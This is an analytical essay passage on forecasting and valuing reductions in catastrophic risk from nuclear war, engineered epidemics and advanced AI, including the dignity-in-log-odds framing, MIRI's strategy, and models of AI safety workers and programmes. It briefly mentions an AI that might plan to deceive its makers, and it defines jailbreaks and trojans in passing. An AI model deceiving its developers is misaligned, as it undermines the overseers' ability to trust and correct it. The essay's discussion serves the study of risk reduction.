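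Judging how much a measure would reduce risk is difficult even with past evidence. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (2024) points out that a policy that worked once may have a different effect later, even on the same people in the same place.

### Six policies against nuclear war

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. They explicitly asked for the causal effect of measures on that chance. In judging a US-Russia arms treaty, for example, participants were to count the weapons it would remove but not the better relations it would reveal, though nobody can check how well they separated the two.

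Of the six general policies in the survey, two were clear favourites: a secure communications network for leaders of nuclear-armed states to use in a crisis, and "failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its weapons could be used by accident or because of a false alarm.

| Median estimate | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk by 2045 | 5% | 1% | 5 |
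| Share of the risk that all six policies would remove | 50% | 42% | 1.2 |
| Baseline × share, in percentage points | 2.5 | 0.42 | 6.0 |
| Median of participants' own cuts in points | 2 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| Share that the crisis network would remove | 25% | 15% | 1.7 |
| Baseline × share, in percentage points | 1.25 | 0.15 | 8.3 |
| Median of participants' own cuts in points | 0.85 | 0.1 | 8.5 |

The two groups' estimates of the baseline risk differ fivefold, but the groups largely agree on what share of that risk the six policies would remove. Their estimated reductions are also close when measured in bits, at about 1.0 and 0.8. In percentage points, the reductions differ six- or sevenfold, mostly because the baselines differ.

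The experts also differed less among themselves about the share of the risk the crisis network would remove than about the reduction in percentage points. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 10% to 51% of the risk, a fivefold range, and from 0.02 to 4.4 percentage points, a 220-fold range.

A donor choosing among these six policies wouldn't have needed to know which group was right about the baseline. Participants ranked the policies by where they would like $500 million to go, and the average ranks gave the same order in both groups. The crisis network came first, failsafe reviews second, and ending the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons last. Around a tenth of participants thought ending sole authority would increase the risk.

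This supports the suggestion in *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* (2019) to ask experts how much each countermeasure reduces a risk, without asking how large the risk is. Their answers are enough to compare the donor's two grants, since both aim to prevent the same catastrophe. Comparing either grant with work on nuclear war also requires estimating the size of each risk, because halving a 20% risk reduces the chance of catastrophe much more than halving a 1% risk.

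Agreement on shares may also mean less than it appears to, because someone who knows little about a policy may pick a round number such as 10% or 25%. A rough check is whether the answers are consistent with each other. If the six policies worked independently, multiplying out the experts' median for each would give a 65% cut in risk, but the experts expected only 50% from the bundle, presumably because the policies overlap. The same calculation gives 36% for the superforecasters, who expected 42%. The policies may reinforce one another, or the difference may be an accident of combining medians.

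No one will know who was right until 2045, so Williams and colleagues instead scored participants on how well they predicted the experts' median answers. These scores didn't correlate significantly with opinions about how effective the policies would be, so the donor can't use them to decide whose estimates to trust.

### What $500 million might buy

A donor usually can't buy a policy. She can only pay for an attempt to get it adopted. Williams and colleagues therefore also asked how likely each policy was to be implemented, with and without $500 million for a non-profit team working on it. For the crisis network, the experts' median rose from 15% to 25% with the money, and the superforecasters' from 10% to 18%. The reduction in risk from the grant is then

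baseline risk × share removed by the policy × increase in the chance of adoption.

This gives 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.00125, or 1,250 chances in a million, for the experts, and 0.01 × 0.15 × 0.08 = 0.00012, or 120 in a million, for the superforecasters. (These aren't microdooms, because a war that kills 10 million people isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe.) The experts' result is about ten times the superforecasters', because their baseline is 5 times as high, their figure for the policy's effect is 1.7 times as high and their figure for the effect of the money is 1.25 times as high.

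These products are only illustrative, because multiplying medians can give a figure that matches no expert's estimate. Suppose three experts put the baseline risk at 1%, 5% and 20%, and think a policy would remove 25%, 10% and 40% of it, respectively. The median baseline is 5% and the median reduction is 25%, which multiply to 1.25 percentage points. But multiplying each expert's own two numbers gives reductions of 0.25, 0.5 and 8 points, with a median of 0.5 and a mean of 2.9. A donor who gives each expert equal weight should use the mean, most of which comes from the third expert's answer.

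The choice of medians matters in the real data too. Participants themselves estimated the cut in points and the factor by which the money would raise the chance of adoption (the median factor was 1.4 for experts and 1.3 for superforecasters). These estimates give about 510 chances in a million for the experts and 30 for the superforecasters.

Williams and colleagues warn against using the survey to estimate cost-effectiveness, because it treats every catastrophe above 10 million deaths alike. Reducing the risk by 1,250 chances in a million would save 12,500 lives in expectation if the typical catastrophe killed 10 million people, but 1.25 million if it killed a billion.

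### Two safeguards against an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes another survey, which asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters how likely humans are to cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, but 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

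In another scenario, AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that case, and at 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. One would keep the most advanced models closed and protected against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The other would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

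In that scenario, the safeguards would thus remove 0.85 percentage points, about two-thirds of the risk and nearly all of what AI had added. If the scenario doesn't happen, they can remove at most the 0.3% baseline. For someone who gives the scenario a 20% chance, it contributes 0.17 points to the expected reduction, on top of whatever the safeguards would achieve otherwise.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Going by the experts' conditional forecasts, their estimate of the risk should then have risen to about 1.5%. When the institute later asked 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, however, the median estimate was again 0.3%. This is a reason to doubt that people's conditional forecasts match what they will believe once the condition is met, though it doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent,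 because the samples and the exact questions differed.

### Twenty-seven per cent expected, five per cent observed

The same 77 forecasters also predicted the results of a laboratory trial, so their estimates of an effect can be checked against a measured one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the rest could use only the internet. The table shows the trial's results alongside the median forecasts reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues).

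| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The forecasters expected about 21 of the 77 people with AI to succeed, and four did. Superforecasters came closest, but even they predicted three times the actual rate. The trial also rules out a gain near 15 points, since a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −9 to +6 points.

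The trial is much less informative about the ratio, because only nine participants finished the core tasks. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes all three forecasts. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the effect could be anything from a small loss to a large gain. The virologists predicted success rates least accurately, but their forecast ratio of 1.3 is the closest to that estimate. So people who misjudge a baseline badly may still have a fair idea of a relative effect.

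This evidence is limited because it comes from one experiment and from ratios of medians. The trial also measured how much AI models helped people rather than the effect of a safety measure. But the experts overestimated how much a promising tool would help people with a hard task, and the donor's advisers could easily do the same with the student workshops.

The result only slightly changed forecasters' estimates of the risk of an outbreak. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change may be reasonable, because a trial of mid-2025 models is weak evidence of what AI will be able to do in 2028.

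### Which questions are worth answering?

Forecasters who disagree about a distant catastrophe can at least look for nearer events that would change their minds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* (2024). Each gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 and named events that would change that probability substantially. A conditional tree shows these events as branches, with the probability of extinction if each event happens and if it doesn't.

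The interviews produced 75 questions. To compare them, the researchers estimated each question's value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her forecast. A simple version of the calculation multiplies the change from each possible answer by that answer's probability and adds the results. Suppose the donor gives an event a 10% chance, and her forecast of catastrophe would fall from 95% to 86% if it happened and rise to 96% if it did not. She then expects a change of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 points. If an event would cut her forecast to 50% but had only a one in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected change would be about 0.009 points, because the event almost certainly won't happen and her forecast would then barely move.

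Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The highest-rated question was whether AI will cause large-scale deaths and the response will be ineffective. A question about restrictions on computing power scored about a fiftieth as much. However, only eight forecasters rated the questions, and the interviews took a lot of work.

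An event can be informative without being a good thing to bring about, so this doesn't mean restrictions on computing power would be a fiftieth as useful as anything else. The donor also needs narrower information than these forecasters did. News that cut her overall forecast from 95% to 80% shouldn't affect her present choice if the treaty work remained better than the workshops. If she heard that no government would read the treaty research, her forecast might not change, but she should change her mind about the grant.

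### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom has to be able to justify the probability it acts on. An insurer can justify one with records of past accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids from how often small ones hit, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster can support only with a good record on other questions.

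Narayanan and Kapoor think such a record proves very little about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, but the second never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score. Under another common rule, the Brier score, it would take about a trillion. The logarithmic rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for an event that then happens, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to err on the side of higher estimates.

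They conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible, and should not restrict AI development. They add that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. This objection is fair, because the claim that restrictions raise the risk is also a forecast of a marginal effect and needs the same kind of support as any other.

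Another reader objected that AI risk has no clear baseline against which to measure a policy's effect. The baseline for an asteroid is the risk if nobody does anything, but AI has no equivalent, since companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them. The donor can avoid this problem by using as her baseline the world in which everyone else carries on and she keeps her money. That baseline is clearly defined, even if nobody knows how risky it is.

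But track records help even less with small effects than with p(doom). To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 95% to 94.9%, a researcher would need to observe about 750,000 worlds with the treaty grant and as many without it. People can test the smaller claims behind the donor's figure, such as whether inspectors can detect a hidden data centre. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of that sort. They think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can be useful, because the events aren't unique and forecasters can build up a record.

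### The 2026 dispute over funding

Even a reliable forecast does little good if nobody acts on it. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a writer once ranked first on the prediction market Manifold complained that the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, has put nearly $100 million into forecasting. The writer credited the movement's other spending with getting hens out of cages and saving lives from malaria, but could not name a decision that forecasting had demonstrably improved.

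The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised US national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. In one public example, the 2022 tournament partly inspired the grantmaker Coefficient Giving to ask for proposals for better tests of AI. That is a modest result for an organisation that, by the critic's account, has received tens of millions of dollars.

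He disclosed his financial interest and acknowledged the field's failings, including that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress. He also argued that the most helpful forecasts for decision-makers are often estimates of how much a policy would change a risk, and that prediction markets have no good way of collecting them. (He expects AI to make forecasts of all kinds over a hundred times cheaper.) For a donor comparing two grants, the best reason to pay for such surveys is that they can collect these estimates, since a betting market on extinction wouldn't help her.

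One commenter, however, thought superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk were absurdly low and that the institute's advice might have made the companies' policies worse. Outsiders can't tell whether the advice helped, because it is secret. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, another post from 2026, adds that even organisations that champion forecasting struggle to use it in their own grantmaking.

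Some forecasters don't expect their numbers to guide decisions directly. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the critic's post, an organiser of yearly surveys about AI progress said the surveys are meant to show how fast AI is progressing compared with what people expected, and who predicts it well. A researcher who helps run the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, knew of no randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, but was working on one.

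## Does counting in log-odds or dignity help?

Even if the donor knew exactly what her two grants would achieve, she would be comparing 94.9% with 94.999%, which feel the same to her. One proposed remedy is to measure progress in log-odds. On that scale, going from a 1% chance of survival to 2% is about as large a step as going from 50% to 67%, so a gain of one percentage point counts for more when survival is very unlikely. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky put this idea in emotional terms by proposing that humanity try to "die with dignity".

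### A goal that can always go up

Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had spent about two decades working on how to build superhuman AI safely. He wrote that MIRI had not solved the problem and that he expected nobody else to solve it in time. He observed that people find it hard to keep working when the outlook is that bad, because doubling the chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%".

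He suggested that they aim to give humanity a little more dignity than it would otherwise have had, rather than aim for survival, which they probably won't get. He measures dignity by the log-odds of survival, so a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival adds one bit of dignity. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a summary by a reader, explains why this might work. Survival is either yes or no, but log-odds can take any value, so a pessimist can always increase them.

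One of Yudkowsky's examples is Chris Olah's research into what goes on inside neural networks. Yudkowsky expected it to produce, at best, an uncertain warning that an AI might be planning to deceive its makers, and he expected their managers to find reasons to ignore the warning. He still thought it more dignified for humanity to die after a warning than without one.

This example shows a weakness of the word "dignity". In everyday speech, a brave failure is dignified even if it never had a chance, but in log-odds, an ignored warning is worth something only because somebody might have heeded it. One reader stressed that people earn no dignity points for attempts they believe can't affect the outcome. If the donor funds whichever grant looks more heroic, she is using the everyday meaning and may choose the wrong grant.

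Yudkowsky published the post on April 1, which left many readers unsure whether he meant it. A colleague at MIRI later posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares endorsed. The title, which announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, was a joke, and so was a closing exchange that pretends the whole post is an April Fool's joke. The pessimism and the advice were sincere, though "0%" loosely meant a very low number.

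The colleague added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and didn't require its researchers to share the forecast or the framing. He had surveyed them about a year earlier, and the five who replied put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

### Does it keep people going?

The evidence on motivation is people's descriptions of their own reactions, which differ. One reader wrote that making dignity the goal felt the same as giving up. Another said the post had helped convince them to try to solve the alignment problem themselves. A third proposed replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout. The MIRI colleague recommended trying several attitudes and keeping whichever works.

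Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is probably doomed and should maximise its log-odds of survival. He objects only to the mindset of "dying with dignity", which makes him think of a terminally ill patient who is at peace and has stopped fighting. He prefers "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player. A player who is far behind gains nothing by limiting her losses, so she should work out which draws would let her win and play so that she can use one if it comes.

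Suppose a card player will lose next turn unless she draws one of two winning cards from the 40 left in her deck, and she can play them only if she saves her resources now. Saving gives her a 5% chance of winning, while spending the resources to make the score closer gives her none. With extinction, as in the card game, a narrow defeat is no better than a heavy one, so Ladish's phrase "play to your outs" describes the aim more accurately than "dignity" in its everyday sense.

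Ladish and Yudkowsky also disagree about hope, though each may be right about what works for him. Yudkowsky advises people not to invest emotionally in a reward they probably won't get, while Ladish says that thinking about a glorious future helps him get up in the morning. He thinks he can do this without fooling himself about the odds.

*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* keeps expected utility (EU), the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probability, as the goal instead of substituting log-odds or dignity. It argues that even if we're probably doomed, trying hard has about as much expected value as saving the civilisation of a whole planet, because success would save a cosmic one. It advises people to let bad news hurt and then go back to choosing the action with the highest expected value.

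This keeps the donor's attention on what she really wants. But the estimate depends on how much one person can do. If her efforts have a one in a billion chance of making the difference, the claim holds only if the future is worth a billion present-day civilisations. David Thorstad's argument about continuing dangers gives reason to doubt that it is. The estimate also won't help someone who accepts the calculation and still feels nothing.

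Soares had earlier advised people to detach their mood from the state of the world. He imagines that everybody has a "grim-o-meter" with perhaps twelve settings, which is too coarse to track the fortunes of billions of people. If people set it by the state of the world, it would stay at the maximum for as long as humanity was in danger. He thinks people should instead become grim when the work in front of them is hard and relax when they get the chance, and that they can enjoy a picnic while still taking the world's troubles seriously.

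A gauge stuck at the maximum is a good description of saturation, and Soares's advice is a reason for the donor to stop treating her dread as a measurement. But she can't use the advice to decide which grant is better, and she can't use dignity for that either until she has estimated each grant's effect.

### Does it prevent wishful thinking?

Yudkowsky spends much of the post arguing against acting as if your plan will work on the grounds that everyone will die, and nothing you do will matter, if it doesn't. He thinks people who reason this way soon lose touch with reality, because they rarely stop at one assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they say that we're doomed anyway if it's true, so they assume it's false. If they make five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the world they are planning for has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being real.

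He also expects a plan in such an unfamiliar field to be much less likely to work than it looks, so he treats an apparent 40% chance of success as zero. That is surely too harsh as a general rule, but he is convincing when he complains that people who dismiss every objection with "otherwise we're all dead" tend to produce harmful plans and take resources away from better ones. He thinks that if humanity survives, it will probably be because the problem turned out easier than expected in some way nobody foresaw, and realistic people were in a position to take advantage of it.

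Garfinkel's advice to assume that we are in a tightrope scenario is still safe when both of the donor's grants depend on that assumption equally. If only one of them depends on what she assumes, she makes the mistake Yudkowsky describes. Suppose the treaty work would lower the risk by one percentage point, but only if governments cooperate, which has a 10% chance, while the workshops would lower it by 0.2 points whether or not they cooperate. The treaty work then lowers the risk by an expected 0.1 points, half as much as the workshops. If the donor assumes cooperation because "we're doomed without it", she'll think the treaty work is five times better.

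Ladish admits that his own slogan could encourage such assumptions. He answers that someone without a real out should look for one instead of betting on the nearest substitute. He also thinks it is legitimate to work on one necessary part of a plan, even if the other parts are unlikely to be ready in time. This reasoning is arithmetically sound as long as the person keeps multiplying by the chance that the other parts succeed.

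A reader of his post raised a harder problem, which is that nobody can list humanity's outs the way a Magic player can list the cards in her deck. If one of those outs is that the situation is less bad than it looks, generally useful work will usually be better than betting on one particular rescue. This seems right to me, and it is close to what Yudkowsky recommends.

The logarithms provide none of this protection. Someone who overrates a plan can credit it with ten bits as easily as with ten percentage points. Bits may even make exaggeration harder to notice, because "one bit" sounds modest but means doubling humanity's odds of survival.

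### Can optimists and pessimists agree?

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Paul Christiano made a more technical case for log-odds. He thought people with very different forecasts would agree more easily on how many bits a piece of work is worth than on what share of the risk it removes. He imagined a spectacular success on a research problem that he and Yudkowsky both consider important. It might lower Christiano's estimate of the risk from, say, 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%.

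| Measure of the success | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before and after | 20% to 10% | 99% to 98% |
| Fall in percentage points | 10 | 1 |
| Share of the risk removed | 50% | 1% |
| Odds of survival before and after | 4 to 9 | 1/99 to 1/49 |
| Gain in bits | 1.17 | 1.01 |

The two men seem to disagree fiftyfold when measured by the share of risk removed and tenfold when measured in percentage points, but they nearly agree when measured in bits. Christiano concluded that people often confuse how much the work helps with how doomed we are anyway. He supported this with the model in which research has to reach some threshold of quality.

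The nuclear experts and superforecasters in the previous section agreed on shares of risk, but their baselines were low. At low risk, the share removed almost exactly determines the number of bits gained, but at 99% risk it doesn't. Removing 1% of a 99% risk roughly doubles the chance of survival, a gain of about one bit, while removing 1% of a 5% risk gains only about 0.015 bits.

Another commenter explained the idea with a combination lock. Two people are trying to open it in the dark and can't tell how many dials it has. They learn that the first digit is 3, which rules out nine of ten possibilities and so counts as log₂(10), or about 3.32, bits of progress. If the lock has three dials, they need another 6.64 bits, and if it has ten, they need almost 30. They can disagree about how many bits remain and still agree on how many they have gained.

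Strictly speaking, this example uses the logarithm of the probability of guessing the combination, not the logarithm of the odds. The two hardly differ while the probability is small. With three dials, learning the first digit raises the odds from 1/999 to 1/99, or by 3.33 bits. The two diverge at the last digit, because learning it makes success certain and the odds infinite.

Another comment described survivors of a plane crash swimming west towards a shore. The optimist thinks the shore is just over the horizon and the pessimist thinks it is a thousand miles away, but they agree on how far they have swum.

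In both stories, everybody also agrees on what counts as progress, because the digit is certainly correct and the shore is certainly to the west. AI researchers have no such agreement. In the post, Yudkowsky wrote that Christiano's schemes had no chance of working in time, and by that estimate they add no bits. In a discussion published the previous November, he had called Christiano's foundational ideas wrong, though he praised him for having some. So the two men disagreed about the value of the work as well as the baseline, and changing the unit can't settle that.

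A reader asked Christiano whether log-odds had ever helped in a real conversation. The replies contained explanations and invented examples like these, which show how people could agree but not how often they do.

### Turning bits back into probabilities

For one person with one baseline, bits and percentage points always rank actions in the same order, because the log-odds of survival rise whenever the probability does. The treaty work is worth about 0.03 bits and the workshops about 0.0003, or 1,000 and 10 microdooms. The hundredfold difference is much easier to see in microdooms, because both bit values look tiny. Log-odds are most helpful to somebody who thinks survival is so unlikely that even doubling its probability would look negligible in percentage points, and modest grants don't have effects that large.

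To weigh an action against its cost, the donor has to convert bits back into probability. Suppose a project costs $100 million and adds one bit, whatever the starting odds. Starting from a 5% chance of survival, it adds about 4.5 percentage points, or 360 million lives in expectation, at less than 30 cents each. Starting from one chance in a billion, it saves eight lives in expectation at $12.5 million each, more than the $9.6 million value of a life implied by US Department of Transportation figures.

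The same applies to weighing the work against other goals. One bit equaled about 17 percentage points of probability for the most optimistic of the five MIRI researchers in the survey, and about two points for the most pessimistic. These two researchers could agree on how many bits a measure would add and still reasonably differ on how much to sacrifice for it.

Yudkowsky makes this conversion himself. He writes that he worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, where the success curve is steepest. Once he thought it was far lower, he allowed himself to try a little less hard, which someone who cared only about bits would have had no reason to do.

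A donor can even rank projects in the wrong order if she counts bits separately in each possible world and then averages them. Suppose she has 90% credence that the chance of survival is one in a million, and 10% credence that it is 50%. One project adds two bits in the first world only, and another adds one bit in the second world only. The averages are 1.8 bits and 0.1 bits, so the first project looks 18 times better. But it raises her overall chance of survival by less than 0.0003 percentage points, while the second raises it by 1.7 points, over 6,000 times as much.

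She can avoid the error by calculating her overall probability before taking the logarithm. Yudkowsky's definition uses the overall probability, since it refers to humanity's odds of survival, not the odds in one scenario. But he also urges people to keep living mentally in the world they think is real, and a pessimist who follows that advice could easily count bits only in the scenario she finds most likely.

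### Reading logarithmic scales

People without much practice may misread a logarithmic scale. In 2020 William Ryan and Ellen Evers published four studies in which American online workers looked at graphs of disease cases, mostly of COVID-19. Some saw the data on a linear scale, where equal distances represent equal numbers of cases, while others saw the same data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples.

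In the first two studies, with 266 and 403 participants, people who saw logarithmic graphs made larger errors when predicting the number of cases up to ten days ahead. In the third, with 891 participants, people who saw logarithmic graphs expected slower growth and thought the disease was less dangerous. They were also less supportive of closing businesses and banning gatherings, and less inclined to wear masks.

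Half of the 739 people in the fourth study first watched a video of less than two minutes on how to read both kinds of graph. The video narrowed the gap in their judgements of growth and danger but didn't close it. The researchers were surprised that people who were better with numbers coped no better with the logarithmic scale.

The participants were reading curves of case counts, so this is only indirect evidence about log-odds of survival. A logarithmic scale squeezes large numbers together, which may be why the epidemic looked less threatening. With log-odds the distortion might run the other way, because the scale spreads out probabilities near zero, and a pessimist who judged by distance on it would overrate small gains. That might encourage her to keep working, but it would mislead her about how much to pay for a safety measure.

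No published experiment appears to have tested the dignity framing itself. In a simple test, researchers could recruit people who think catastrophe is very likely and randomly assign each person to see the effects of several grants in percentage points, bits or expected lives saved. They could then compare how closely each group's division of money matched the effects. To measure motivation, they would have to check months later who was still working on the problem.

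### From dignity to a global halt

MIRI has changed its strategy since the post. In 2022 Yudkowsky expected that nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger. He added that persuasion wasn't the main problem, because if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. By 2024 MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of technical research, and it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Such a halt would avoid the problem Yudkowsky described, since it would stop every developer, including those who weren't persuaded.

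MIRI's budget reflects the change. In December 2025, it expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, a category that now covers most of its governance work (MIRI, 2025). It still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. By March 2026, its communications team had grown from five people to 13 (MIRI, 2026).

The tone has changed too. In a September 2026 post marking a year since the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) gave away 1,000 e-books "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". That autumn MIRI could also cite calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees. These calls fall far short of a worldwide halt, but they show that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic when he predicted that nobody would listen, which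 gives some support to his advice to be ready for good surprises.

MIRI doesn't publicly measure its progress in bits. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, it described the book's sales, interviews with millions of views, and members of Congress who said the book had influenced their thinking. It also said it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence, and it did not estimate how much the work had changed humanity's chances of survival.

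## What do explicit models of small risk reductions show?

Unlike MIRI, some people have estimated how much AI safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe. They break the effect of a worker or a grant into factors, put a number on each and calculate the result. Such a model might give the donor better figures than the ones she made up.

### One more worker

Nikola Jurkovic built three simple models of how much existential risk one additional AI safety worker averts over a career. He states the results in microdooms (millionths of absolute risk).

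One model has logarithmic returns, so each new worker adds less than the one before. Suppose a field of some ideal size N would lower the risk by A, compared with having no field at all. A field of n workers then lowers it by A ln n/ln N, and one more worker lowers it further by about

A/(n ln N).

Jurkovic assumes 350 workers, an ideal workforce of 100,000 and a total risk reduction of 20 percentage points. Since ln 100,000 is about 11.5, the next worker averts 0.2/(350 × 11.5), or just under 50 microdooms (he reports 49).

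The field has grown since then. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) cites a September 2025 count of about 1,100 people.

| Model | Assumptions | Microdooms averted per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, 350 workers | 100,000 workers would lower the risk by 20 points | 49 |
| Logarithmic, 1,100 workers | The same | 16 |
| Logarithmic, 3,500 workers | The same | 5 |
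| Linear | Growing from 350 to 10,000 workers lowers the risk by 10 points | 10 |
| Skewed | 350 workers lower the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good | Median 31, mean 286 |

The mean of 286 microdooms per worker is ten percentage points divided by 350, so it is the average contribution of everyone in the field rather than what a newcomer would add. In the logarithmic model, the first 350 workers also lower the risk by about ten points, an average of 291 microdooms each, but the next worker averts fewer than 50. A donor who valued a new recruit at the mean could therefore overstate the benefit about sixfold.

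The number of workers is the only input to the logarithmic model that people can count. Jurkovic chose the 20 points and the ideal size himself, and he calls the models extremely naive. Raising the ideal size to ten million only lowers the result from 49 microdooms to about 35, but doubling the 20 points doubles it. The shape of the curve is also a guess. It assumes that every doubling of the field lowers the risk by 1.2 points, so going from one worker to two helps as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000.

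A donor can still use the formula to rank programmes that recruit workers. If one programme brings in two extra people for $200,000 and another brings in three equally able people for $600,000, the first is twice as good per dollar whatever A and N are, because both cancel. A comparison between recruitment and treaty work does depend on A and N, because treaty work acts on the risk differently.

Her invented figures also seem generous compared with the models' estimates. She supposed that a one-year treaty grant would avert 1,000 microdooms, about as much as 20 whole careers at 49 microdooms each, or 60 at 16.

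Jurkovic points out that one microdoom is worth 8,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many lives would cost $40 million at $5,000 each, roughly what the best charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell achieve. One reader answered that most research has little influence, that somebody else might have done the same work a little later, and that its effects may fade. Another noted that microdooms measure total risk over all time, so two people who agree on how much a project lowers the risk this decade can still differ a hundredfold in microdooms if one expects the dangerous period to last a hundred times longer.

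### Research years instead of risk

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organisation, published models of programmes that train researchers or draw them into the field. The models count quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) instead of estimating risk, which would have required strong assumptions about how research affects survival. One QARY is a year of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is research on making AI systems hard to fool with misleading inputs.

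A professor's year counts as ten scientist years, and an engineer's or doctoral student's year counts as a tenth of one. Research done next year counts for 20% less than research done today. A programme's benefit is the number of quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) its participants produce, minus the number they would have produced without it.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
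|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Safety workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans (hidden flaws planted in a model) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Paying one very able scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
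| CAIS's own summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The social event ranked first mainly because it cost about $15 per participant, compared with $200 for the workshop. The modellers assumed that both would shift people's later research by a similar, very small amount. If only the workshop changes people's careers, the order reverses.

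When readers asked where such assumptions came from, the modellers replied that people with experience of the programmes had estimated which topics participants would work on before and after taking part, and that CAIS had judged how relevant each topic was. One critic said the modelling might help CAIS turn its intuitions into decisions, but that outsiders would learn little from it beyond what those intuitions were. That criticism is fair. The modellers had described most of the inputs as first guesses made after brief thought, and they had not discussed the inputs for the Atlas Fellowship with its main organisers, who were too busy. They calculated that switching between two plausible views about which research is relevant could change a programme's final impact a thousandfold.

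Parts of the ranking are more robust than the total scores. Discounting future research cut the scores of the summer course and the undergraduate stipends by roughly the same factor, about 50, so their relative scores barely changed. The student group's rank depends more on the discount rate, because the group includes doctoral students who will produce research sooner. It ranks first among the four student programmes if the rate is very high and joint last if it is very low.

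The donor could use QARYs to score her student workshops but not the treaty work, because the unit assigns no value to the labour of politicians and lobbyists. QARYs also leave out how much research improves the chance of survival. This makes the numbers easier to defend, but she needs that estimate to compare the workshops with the treaty work.

### Eighteen proposals at three prices

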